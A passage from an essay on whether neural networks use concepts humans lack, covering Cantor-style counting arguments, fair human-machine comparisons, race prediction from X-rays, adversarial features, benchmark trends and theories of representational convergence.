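Schwartz's example from his own field is better evidence. Particle physicists identify top quarks, which are unstable, from the particles they decay into. The traditional method looks for signs physicists expect, such as evidence of another particle, the W boson. A neural network trained on simulated collisions does significantly better. Researchers can extract a few measurable quantities that account for part of its success, but Schwartz writes that the network always does better than those quantities alone. He expects this gap to grow and suggests that machines may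 use concepts people will never understand.

A gap in performance doesn't by itself show that the network uses an unfamiliar concept, let alone one humans could never grasp. Suppose physicists can classify 90 percent of cases correctly using three familiar quantities, while the network gets 95 percent. The extra five points might come from one concept that nobody has, or from hundreds of small corrections to familiar quantities, each of which a physicist could understand.

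The example reveals a problem with the weak form of Explanatory Optimism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring "most" by the share of the variation in a network's behaviour that people can explain. But people might explain nearly all of that variation and still miss the part that lets the network outperform them.

Schwartz's case would be stronger with an argument from the limits of human memory and time, which he doesn't spell out. To understand a concept, a person has to work through enough of its structure to use it. Human memory and lifespan are finite, so if even the shortest adequate explanation of a concept exceeds those limits, no person can understand it, whatever its subject.

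This argument is valid, but it doesn't establish whether any network has such a concept. People can also work around their limits. Schwartz describes how physicists break problems into manageable blocks, simplify them using symmetries, and rely on notation such as Feynman diagrams, which represent long mathematical expressions as drawings. People also divide the work. The makers of an airliner understand as a group how it flies, though no single engineer knows every part. These methods work when the subject has repeated patterns or separable parts, but they don't help with a long list that has no pattern.

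### Counting the possible distinctions

Most possible ways to sort a network's internal states are patternless lists of this kind. Pierucci and colleagues use this fact in an argument about cardinality, the size of a set. They call any set of internal states a property. For example, two on-off units have four states: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The property "the first unit is on" is the set {10, 11}, and "both units have the same value" is {00, 11}. Each state can be in or out of a set, so there are 2⁴ = 16 properties.

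Ten on-off units have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible properties, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. Physicists usually estimate that the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even a very small network therefore has far more possible properties than anyone could name one by one.

The argument itself uses an idealised network, whose activations can be any real number, so that it has infinitely many states:

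1. Every description, whether in words, mathematics or computer code, is a finite string of symbols.
2. One could therefore arrange all possible descriptions in a single numbered list, with the shortest first and those of equal length in alphabetical order.
3. No numbered list can include every property of an infinite set of states.
4. So some properties have no description.

The third step is a theorem of the mathematician Georg Cantor. To see why it holds, choose an endless series of different states and number them. Then compare each description with the state that has the same number. If the first description includes the first state, leave that state out of a new property, and if the description excludes the state, put it in. Do the same with the second description and the second state, and so on. The start of the list might look like this:

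| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description 1 | in | out | in |
| Description 2 | in | in | out |
| Description 3 | out | out | out |
| New property | out | out | in |

The new property differs from the first description at state 1, from the second at state 2, and so on, so it differs from every description on the list.

This proves that no single language can describe every property, but it doesn't identify a property that no language could describe. People could add a symbol to their language for a property it can't describe, and Cantor's method would then produce another property that the enlarged language misses.

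Pierucci and colleagues also concede that the infinite gap disappears for real networks, which have finitely many states. Ten on-off units, for example, have 1,024 states, so a list of 1,024 yes-or-no entries can specify any property of them. Few properties have much shorter descriptions, because there are 2¹⁰²⁴ properties but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of under 1,000 binary digits, enough to describe fewer than one property in 16 million. For real networks, Pierucci and colleagues therefore claim only a gap in complexity, between compact scientific descriptions and arbitrary lists.

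Their other concession, that most properties aren't representations, is more damaging because it means we can infer little from the count about the properties a network does use. Similarly, most possible strings of a million letters are gibberish, but we can't infer from this how many books in a library are readable. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether trained models have xeno-representations.

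Every property that a network uses already has a finite description in the network's weights and code. Suppose the ten on-off units feed into an eleventh, which switches on if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. If the computer stores each of the ten weights and the threshold in eight binary digits, it uses 88 digits in all. The eleventh unit can then compute at most 2⁸⁸ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, or about 3 × 10²⁶. Those 88 digits and the rule for using them completely describe whichever property it computes.

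The same holds for a large model, because its weights and the code that runs them determine how each unit responds to any input. If researchers find that the model uses a direction in activation space instead of a single unit, they can add the direction's coordinates and a cut-off value to the description. A more complicated pattern needs a longer but still finite program.

Pierucci and colleagues themselves count computer code as a form of description. By that standard, every distinction that a real network computes has a description, so none is among the undescribed properties in Cantor's theorem. The reply refutes any claim that a network computes something no finite description could capture. The description's length is still a serious obstacle. Someone who read PaLM's parameters at one per second, without sleeping, would need about 17,000 years to finish.

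### Expressing a concept and understanding it

Even a short description of a concept can leave people without an understanding of it. In an example from Cappelen and Dever, people introduce the word "gloobish" to mean "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". Anyone can apply the word by watching the light, but they learn nothing about what gloobish things have in common. Cappelen and Dever compare this to defining an English word to mean whatever a certain line of ancient Greek means. Someone who can't read Greek could use the new word, but would gain nothing that she couldn't get by quoting the line.

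A complete description of a system can also lack the concepts needed to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare interpretability researchers to a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces perfectly and can see and move every atom. Such a physicist could specify the position of every molecule in a hurricane without having the concept of a hurricane as a rotating storm that draws energy from warm water. That concept is much shorter than a list of positions, and she could use it to predict that the storm will weaken over land.

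Being expressible in principle is a different standard from being understandable by a person. A distinction is expressible if some finite string specifies it, and every distinction a real network computes meets this standard. A person understands the distinction only if she can use it as a concept, which means being able to sort new cases, say what change would move a case from one group to the other, and predict what the network will do as a result.

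She may use tools to do this, but running the network itself shouldn't count. If it did, everyone could already sort cases by every concept the network has, just as anyone can identify gloobish things by watching the red light. A tool helps someone understand a concept only if it lets her answer questions about new cases without consulting the network again. A weather map can do this for storms, because someone who has learned to read such maps can use tomorrow's to work out where the wind will be strongest. But a person who has watched the red light for years still has to look at it to classify the next case.

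## Whether human and machine abilities overlap

General arguments can't settle whether any existing network uses a concept that people lack. Researchers looking for one often start from a difference in abilities, because a machine that succeeds where people fail might be using a distinction they don't have. But a test can make people and machines look more different than they are, so it matters which differences remain in a fair comparison.

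### Fair comparisons

Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should allow for whatever stops a machine from showing what it knows, and then see whether it still differs from humans. Psychologists take the same care with babies. Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall. They might know nothing about gravity, but clumsy hands would also explain the behaviour. When psychologists show babies an object floating without support, the babies stare at it longer than at an object resting on a surface, as if surprised.

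Chimpanzees don't have the vocal tract to speak English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language as well as the vocal tract for speech.

One of Firestone's examples of a misleading test involves small patches cut from photographs. People can recognise an airplane from a patch showing its cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy collapses if the patch is slightly smaller. Image-classifying networks' accuracy on the same patches declined gradually. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people rely on discrete "atoms" of recognition and that networks do not. However, they had chosen the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose patches by testing the networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed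 too.

Firestone treats the remaining difference, that people and networks need different patches of a picture, as relatively minor. It is minor if the question is whether both recognise objects by the same kind of process. It may matter more if the question is whether they use the same concepts, because the parts of a picture a system relies on are evidence of what it distinguishes.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) observe that researchers readily point out when a language model has passed a test without the competence it was meant to measure, but seldom ask whether a model has failed a test despite having that competence. They call this neglect "auxiliary oversight". In their main example, Lakretz and colleagues tested whether people and models could match verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, such as "the keys that the man near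 the cabinets holds are old". People did better, but they had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen gave models a prompt containing a few examples, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

How a question is asked can also hide an ability. Hu and Frank found that models often did better when researchers compared the models' probabilities for "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when they asked the models which sentence was better English. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about false-belief tests, which check whether someone can tell that another person will act on a mistaken belief. A model that has learned only to continue text may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the correct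 continuation a higher probability.

Excuses like this could explain away any failure, so they need to be tested. Models can solve letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (MNQ), but Lewis and Mitchell found that they do worse when the puzzle uses a scrambled alphabet. They concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models do unreliably without a tool for running code. Giving a model such a tool would help distinguish the two explanations. Its performance on scrambled alphabets should recover if counting is the obstacle, but improve little if the model can't reason by analogy.

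Millière and Rathkopf also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a procedure unlike the human one can't be a real competence. A related mistake is to judge machines against an idealised picture of people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the term "anthropofabulation" for this, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* applies it to criticisms of neural networks. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of a critic who demands nearly perfect grammar from a model before crediting it with competence, but dismisses people's slips as performance errors.

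### Reading race from X-rays

Machines also succeed at tasks that people apparently can't do. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. Their chest X-rays came from three datasets, each with images from more than 50,000 patients.

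They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC). For Black patients, for instance, the AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for "Black" than a randomly chosen patient from another group. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows how the AUC changed with the images and information available.

| What the classifier received | AUC |
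|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the dataset it trained on | 0.97–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from a different dataset | 0.91–0.98 |
| X-rays with the brightest pixels dimmed to hide bone density (Black patients) | 0.95–0.96 |
| X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
| No image, only age, sex, disease and body build | 0.64–0.65 |

In another test, Gichoya and colleagues filtered the X-rays to remove either the fine texture or the broad shapes. Networks trained on the images with only fine texture still did well when the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize the images as X-rays. When the images were made smaller, the AUC stayed above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels and was better than chance even at 4 by 4.

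The signal was not confined to one part of the X-ray. In *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, the researchers divided each X-ray into nine squares. Removing any one square left the AUC for White patients at 0.90 or 0.91. Networks given only one square scored 0.87 or 0.88 on the top row but as little as 0.60 on the bottom row.

The claim that experts can't identify race from X-rays has weaker support. Gichoya and colleagues rely on what radiologists believe, and do not report an experiment that trained radiologists, like the networks, on thousands of X-rays labelled by race. The comparison is therefore incomplete by Firestone's standard. Still, practice seems unlikely to help with images that radiologists couldn't even recognise as X-rays.

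It is harder to say what the networks detected. Gichoya and colleagues checked the obvious candidates, and none predicted race well by itself. Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses gave at most 0.61. But when they trained a network on data in which the racial groups had the same distribution of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75. Disease may have contributed more than the other checks suggest, although balancing a dataset can also leave fewer images to learn from.

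Later work traced part of the signal to how hospitals take X-rays. Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that technical settings affect the prediction, and that allowing for them reduces a bias in diagnosis. One such setting is the direction of the beam, which usually enters through the back but often enters through the chest if a patient is too ill to stand. If the groups in a dataset differ in how often this happens, a network can use the direction as a clue to race. Gichoya and colleagues had found that prediction still worked within a single hospital and with a single type of equipment, but one hospital can use more than one direction.

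Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, therefore left out side views. They trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and trained a probe to predict race from its activations. The probe's AUC was 0.64 on images from the same source and 0.62 on images from another. Banerjee and colleagues had obtained 0.80 to 0.86 with a similar design, but the two studies selected patients and images differently, so the difference can't be attributed to any one change. When Sutariya and Petersen cropped the images to a box around the lungs, the AUC on images from the other source fell from 0.62 to 0.59, with almost no loss in diagnostic performance.

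A probe may be able to read a patient's race from a network even when race doesn't affect the network's diagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen cite work by Glocker and colleagues, who found that race could be read about as well from networks trained to detect disease as from one trained on everyday photographs. The disease networks had therefore learned little or nothing about race that they needed for diagnosis.

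Results from other kinds of scan are also mixed. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that neural networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, even at a different hospital. Predictions of race were less accurate and carried over poorly between hospitals. The study attributes these predictions to other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large sets of patients.

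None of this shows that the X-ray networks have an unfamiliar concept. They predict race, a human category that people supplied as labels. Like the top-quark network that Schwartz describes, they might get their advantage by adding together many familiar clues. Burns and colleagues, whom Sutariya and Petersen also cite, could predict race from just a count of the pixels in each shade of grey. People can understand such a count even though they can't make one by looking at an X-ray.

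### Patterns in pictures that people can't see

X-ray clues might be too scattered for people to notice. In other cases, people see no difference between two pictures that a network puts in different classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a network misclassify it. For example, a photograph of an orange may look the same after the change, but the network labels it "power drill". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the networks were responding to patterns that really do predict what is in a picture. Many researchers had regarded such errors as flaws in the networks.

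They use "feature" for any property of a picture that one can express as a number, whether or not a network represents it. Suppose *x* is a picture and *y* is its label, +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and a feature *f* gives each picture a number. The feature is useful if the average of

*y* · *f*(*x*)

is above zero, so that cats tend to get positive numbers and dogs negative ones. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an adversary has changed every picture in the most damaging way allowed. For example, a feature that measures the shape of the ears might average 0.6. If small changes to the pixels can lower this by at most 0.2, it stays at 0.4 and the feature is robust. A faint texture might average 0.5, but if small changes can lower it by 0.8, it falls to −0.3 and now points to the wrong animal. Such a feature is useful but non-robust.

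Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that helps, and makes no distinction between ears and the faint texture. To find out whether non-robust features are enough for classifying pictures, Ilyas and colleagues carried out the following experiment:

1. Train a network in the usual way on a standard set of labelled photographs.
2. For each photograph, choose a new target class, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "every cat becomes a dog".
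3. Make a small change to the photograph so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Replace the original label with the target class. A picture that people still see as a cat now has the label "dog".
5. Train a new network from scratch on these altered pictures and their new labels.
6. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

To a person, almost everything in the new training set looks mislabelled, yet networks trained on it classified ordinary photographs with good accuracy. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned from the visible shapes would have learned to label cat shapes as dogs, and would have got ordinary cats wrong. To get them right, the networks had to use something in the small changes that also occurs in real pictures of cats.

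The experiment shows that a network can classify pictures using patterns people don't see. Buckner has argued that these patterns might be artefacts, or might be real regularities that are invisible to us. A lens flare is an artefact because the camera produces it and it isn't part of the scene. An artefact can still be useful for prediction within one collection of pictures, just as snow in the background can help to tell wolves from huskies. Good accuracy on test pictures from the same collection therefore doesn't show whether a pattern is an artefact or a regularity in the world.

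Ilyas and colleagues point out that adversarial changes made for one network often fool another trained separately, and suggest that both have learned the same non-robust features. This is a reason to doubt that these features are all quirks of a single network. But two networks trained on the same collection of pictures could learn the same artefacts, so better evidence would come from networks trained on pictures from different sources.

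Some of the hidden patterns may be familiar details to which the network gives unusual weight. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. These parts predict the animal well, but an adversary can alter them with little visible effect.

Some adversarial examples don't depend on a useful pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for such cases. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues more broadly that non-robust features are less useful than natural ones, because networks don't learn good general representations from them alone.

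Firestone notes that some "invisible" adversarial changes are too small for an ordinary computer screen to display, so people never had a chance to see them. To make the comparison fairer, Elsayed and colleagues placed a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that still fooled the networks. The changes needed to turn "cat" into "dog" now added doglike features that people could see. When people saw the altered pictures only briefly, they also tended to say "dog". In this case, part of the apparent difference between human and machine vision came from the eye.

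People can also see some of what a network responds to when its answer looks absurd. Researchers have produced images that look like meaningless patterns but that a network confidently labels "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". A person might describe one as grey bars on a swirling background. The network can't give that answer, because it must choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose from such labels too, the participants agreed with the network more often than chance. Firestone explains that participants needn't believe the image is a crossword puzzle, only that this label fits better than "bagel" or "starfish".

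This suggests that the network's label depends partly on something people can see, such as a grid of light and dark bars. But even if people agree with the network more often than chance, there may be many images whose labels nobody could guess. The finding also doesn't apply to the relabelled photographs, in which people see an ordinary cat and no clue to the network's label.

### Correct definitions and odd errors

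Machines also fail at tasks that are easy for people who know the subject. A language model might explain that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, and then write a verse that doesn't rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) measured such failures in seven models across 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time.

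When a model defined a concept correctly, Mancoridis and colleagues asked it to classify examples, generate new ones and edit existing ones. Their "potemkin rate" is the share of these tasks that the model got wrong. They report high rates for every model and in every subject area they tested.

Teachers often accept a good definition as a sign of understanding, because people who can define a concept can usually apply it. If this is less true of language models, tests designed for people will overestimate what the models understand. Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which they asked a model ten further questions only after it had defined the concept and classified several examples correctly.

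The rate is an imperfect measure of the difference between people and machines. Plenty of students can recite the definition of a sonnet and then write a bad one, so a fair comparison needs people to answer the same questions. Applying a concept can also require an unrelated skill, so a model that understands what a haiku is may still miscount the syllables. Finally, the results describe models available by June 2025, and several generations have followed.

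The pattern of a model's errors could be more informative than its error rate. If a model classifies verses by a stable rule that differs from its stated definition, it may be using the familiar word for a different concept. If its answers change from one attempt to the next, it may have no settled concept. In both cases the model applies the definition less well than a competent person, but only in the first would researchers have reason to look for an unfamiliar concept.

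Researchers can compare human and machine errors by checking whether they fall on the same cases. Suppose a person and a network each classify 90 percent of 1,000 pictures correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on about 810 pictures and both wrong on about 10, so they would match on 82 percent. A common measure removes this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

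If they share 10 of their 100 errors, κ is 0, and if they share all of them, κ is 1. If they share 55, they agree on 91 percent of the pictures, which gives κ = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Their accuracy is the same in all three cases, so it would not show the difference. In 2020, this kind of analysis of image classifiers suggested that people and networks still used very different strategies.

A network can use a different strategy from people without using an unfamiliar concept. Texture and shape are both familiar to people, but many networks relied more on texture, so they classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on pictures in which texture gave no clue to the object, and the networks began to rely on shape, as people do.

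### Whether the gap is stable

Such results can also go out of date quickly. In 2020, Firestone thought he had found one difference that survived a fair comparison. Kim and colleagues had trained nine image-classifying networks on simple drawings of two shapes. The networks could learn whether one shape was inside the other, but they performed at or near chance when deciding whether the shapes were the same, which people find trivial. People and networks had the same choice of answers, and poor eyesight could hardly explain why people did better.

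Newer systems of a different design do well on harder visual puzzles. In the ARC-AGI-2 test, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Many of the rules depend on which shapes match. OpenAI's model o3 scored 3.0 percent in May 2025, and by September 2026 OpenAI's own table listed a score of 95.0 percent. Kim and colleagues may still be right about the type of network they tested, but newer systems can clearly handle relations such as whether two shapes match.

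ARC-AGI-3, from the same test-makers, is more demanding because the solver has to explore a small game-like environment and discover its goal. People can solve every environment. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best of the leading models scored 0.50 percent. In July, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16 percent for the model of that name. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported 62.7 percent for OpenAI's newest model.

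The last figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what information it receives. On the same day, the model scored 99.9 percent with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the record of earlier steps. A fair comparison between models requires the standard harness. But anyone asking whether the model has the competence at all should also consider the higher score, just as a psychologist wouldn't judge a student's grasp of algebra only by sums done without paper. The help matters too, because a solver that needs a specially arranged record may cope less well in an unfamiliar setting.

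The early scores also exaggerate the overall gap between people and machines, because test-makers choose puzzles that people can solve and existing models can't. A low score at launch therefore reveals a weakness that somebody searched for, but is little evidence of how many such weaknesses exist. A high score eighteen months later doesn't show that no such weaknesses remain, since the next test may expose others.

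### From abilities to concepts

A difference in abilities that survives these checks may still come from more memory or practice rather than from an unfamiliar concept. The relabelling experiment is closer to evidence of such a concept than the X-ray studies are, because it shows that networks can classify pictures using patterns people don't see. But a network might use hundreds of unrelated traces, each useful for one class of picture, without any distinction that it reuses across situations.

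To argue that an X-ray network uses an unfamiliar concept, researchers would first have to account for everything they can already measure, including disease, the position of the machine and the distribution of grey shades. If the network still outperformed a classifier given all this information, they could look inside the network for one distinction that explained the advantage. Altering that distinction should change the network's predictions, and the distinction should sort new patients consistently. The case would be stronger if the same distinction were used for chest X-rays, mammograms and spine scans. Gichoya and colleagues trained separate networks for these, so their success with many kinds of image doesn't show that the networks shared anything beyond the label they were trained to predict.

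## Reasons to expect shared concepts

Finding such a distinction in an X-ray network would show that people and machines differ in one concept, not in most. There are general reasons to expect a large overlap. Some concepts may be so simple or useful that almost any capable learner finds them. Separately trained networks also seem to become more alike as they improve. Finally, language models learn from text that people wrote.

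### Concepts that any problem-solver would find

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that people could talk to intelligent extraterrestrials who wanted to cooperate, because both sides would think in similar ways. Every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials, so it needs some means of representing objects, causes and goals. For instance, 50 features of a scene can combine in about a quadrillion ways. A creature that treated each combination as new would never see the same thing twice, so it could never learn from experience. Dividing scenes into objects lets a creature reuse what it has learned.

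His other argument, which he called sparseness, is that some ideas have no close substitutes. He and his student Daniel Bobrow listed the simplest Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols by following a short set of rules, and looked at what the first few thousand did. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all made a string of symbols longer by one, again and again, which is a simple form of counting. Minsky concluded that a mind that tries simple processes first will find ordinary counting long before it finds any alternative.

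Arithmetic is also hard to change slightly. If someone removes the number 4 and makes 2 plus 2 equal 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once they have adjusted everything else to fit, they have the old numbers with new names. If they instead make 139 and 145 the same number, then 6 equals 0 and 4 plus 5 equals 3. Mathematicians use such systems, but they don't work for ordinary counting. Minsky's explanation is that few short sets of rules exist and each has an enormous number of consequences, so usually no other short set has only slightly different consequences.

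Minsky thought sparseness could also explain why people understand each other. Two meanings of "green" might differ without anyone noticing, but one would probably be far more complicated, and people would have learned the simpler one. Goodman's grue is a problem for this argument, because which of two definitions is simpler depends on the words one starts with. The list of Turing machines likewise depends on how one writes the rules. Counting would probably come early in any reasonable notation, but it is less clear that "cat" or "debt" would.

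Minsky called his arguments "very weak" and expected sparseness to fail for complicated things, which can vary in many ways. The arguments are most convincing for the concepts of number, object and cause. We can learn little from them about distinctions that depend on thousands of pixels, where a modern network seems more likely to differ from people. Networks also adjust millions of weights at once instead of trying out rules from the shortest upwards, so sparseness applies to them only if training favours simple solutions for some other reason.

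### Natural latents

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed a related idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that many kinds of minds that learn about the same world will arrive at much the same high-level concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when one mind's concepts must be recoverable from another's.

The theorem concerns latent variables. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but that isn't itself one of them, such as the temperature behind a set of thermometer readings. Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two groups of observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could work out the value of hers, whichever variable Bob uses. Her variable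 Λ must then meet two conditions:

1. Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, *X*₁ carries no further information about *X*₂. In symbols, P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).
2. Redundancy: *X*₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is *X*₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Suppose a tank of water is at either 20 or 21 degrees all day, with equal probability. A thermometer that shows only these two values is right four times out of five, and its errors are independent. Someone takes 25 readings in the morning (*X*₁) and 25 in the afternoon (*X*₂). The majority in each set is wrong only about once in 2,700 times.

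| Possible latent variable | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The water's temperature | yes | very nearly |
| The temperature and the day of the week | yes | no, because the readings don't reveal the day |
| How many morning readings were 21 | yes | no, because the afternoon readings don't reveal the exact number |
| A constant, such as the number 1 | no, because it doesn't explain why the two batches tend to agree | yes |

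Only the temperature comes close to meeting both conditions. If Alice uses it, Bob can use any variable in the table that satisfies mediation, and the temperature can still be worked out from his variable almost without error. The morning and afternoon readings are related only through what Bob's variable captures, and either batch reveals the temperature, so his variable must contain that information too.

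The converse of the theorem also holds, so only a natural latent gives Alice the guarantee. Bob could use either the morning readings or the afternoon readings as his latent variable, because each set trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable can be recovered from each set alone only if it meets the redundancy condition.

Real cases meet the theorem's conditions only approximately, and the guarantee weakens gradually as the conditions are met less closely. Wentworth and Lorell calculate this for two batches of 1,000 tosses of a coin with unknown bias. Seeing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about whether heads or tails had the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for the result of a fair toss. The theorem then implies that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

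If many human concepts are natural latents, the theorem gives a reason to expect machines to have the information needed for them. But a real network may break the theorem's assumptions:

- Alice and Bob must make the same predictions. A machine that outperforms people makes different ones, so the theorem doesn't cover the cases that most suggest an unfamiliar concept, such as the X-ray networks.
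- Bob's variable must account for the whole relationship between the two groups of observations. A network that recognises wolves by the snow may have no variable that explains why the front and back halves of a wolf go together.
- The two learners must divide the world into the same groups of observations.

Some pairs of observations also have no natural latent. In those cases, the theorem doesn't rule out either learner using variables that the other can't recover.

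Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee doesn't limit how hard the translation may be. Bob can satisfy it with a raw list of readings. Similarly, the pixels of a photograph determine whether it shows a cat, but a camera that stores the pixels doesn't have the concept of a cat. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition, which they don't prove, is that systems with limited capacity will tend to represent natural latents directly, since a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how the observations are related.

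### Measuring whether networks converge

If the structure of the world favours certain concepts, separately trained networks should come to resemble one another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks with different training data and objectives are indeed converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall, because the hypothesis treats pictures and sentences as different shadows of the same events.

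Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. As a network has to do more tasks, fewer representations work for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find the best solution if there is one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which is one way Minsky's argument could apply to networks.

They also prove that convergence occurs in an idealised world, where every event has exactly one picture and one description, and no two events share either. A learner practises telling whether two observations occurred close together in time. The best solution makes the similarity between observations *a* and *b* equal, apart from a constant, to

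log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))].

For example, if red and orange things appear together four times as often as they would by chance, the similarity of red and orange is log 4, or about 1.39. Because pictures and descriptions match one to one, the words "red" and "orange" also appear together four times as often as they would by chance. A learner that sees only pictures therefore learns the same similarities as one that reads only descriptions.

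Real pictures and sentences don't match one to one. As Huh and colleagues acknowledge, a description may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and no picture plainly expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". Researchers therefore have to measure convergence between real networks.

Researchers compare networks by which inputs each one treats as similar, rather than unit by unit, because the seventh unit of one network doesn't correspond to the seventh unit of another. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision networks and their captions to language models, then found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each network. The score for two networks is the average share of neighbours they have in common. With two neighbours instead of ten, a vision network might place a kitten in a basket nearest to a puppy in a basket and a sleeping cat, while a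 language model places the kitten's caption nearest to those for the sleeping cat and a tiger. The networks share one of two neighbours, so that item scores 0.5.

Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision networks, but the agreement score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement plus some noise, or major differences between the networks.

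Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses every pair of items and not just the nearest ones. Each network gets a table of the similarities between all pairs of items, which researchers centre by subtracting averages. If the two centred tables are *A* and *B*, then

CKA = ⟨*A*, *B*⟩ / (‖*A*‖ × ‖*B*‖),

where ⟨*A*, *B*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖*A*‖ is the square root of the sum of *A*'s squared entries. Identical tables score 1.

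### Why larger models looked more alike

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that a network's size can raise such scores even if the networks have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of activations in a layer. In a very wide layer, the activations for different pictures can point in almost unrelated directions. Two such tables then look alike because both have large numbers on the diagonal, where each picture is compared with itself, and small numbers elsewhere. If two unrelated networks each spread 1,024 pictures evenly over 100 dimensions, their CKA will be about 0.10 on average. With 500 dimensions, it will be about 0.49. The chance score for ten nearest neighbours stays at about 0.01 whatever the width.

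The other cause is depth. Researchers usually don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600. The highest of 1,600 scores will tend to be larger than the highest of 144 by chance alone.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. They recomputed the highest score for each of many shuffles and set a threshold τ that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceeded. For measures whose maximum is 1, the calibrated score is

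(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, while a large pair scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. Their calibrated scores are 0.20 and about 0.17, so the apparent increase becomes a small decrease.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision network and a language model. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the ranking of the language models by ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. As the language models improved, they increasingly matched the vision networks in which items they placed close together, but not in how far apart they placed them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on which items are near each other.

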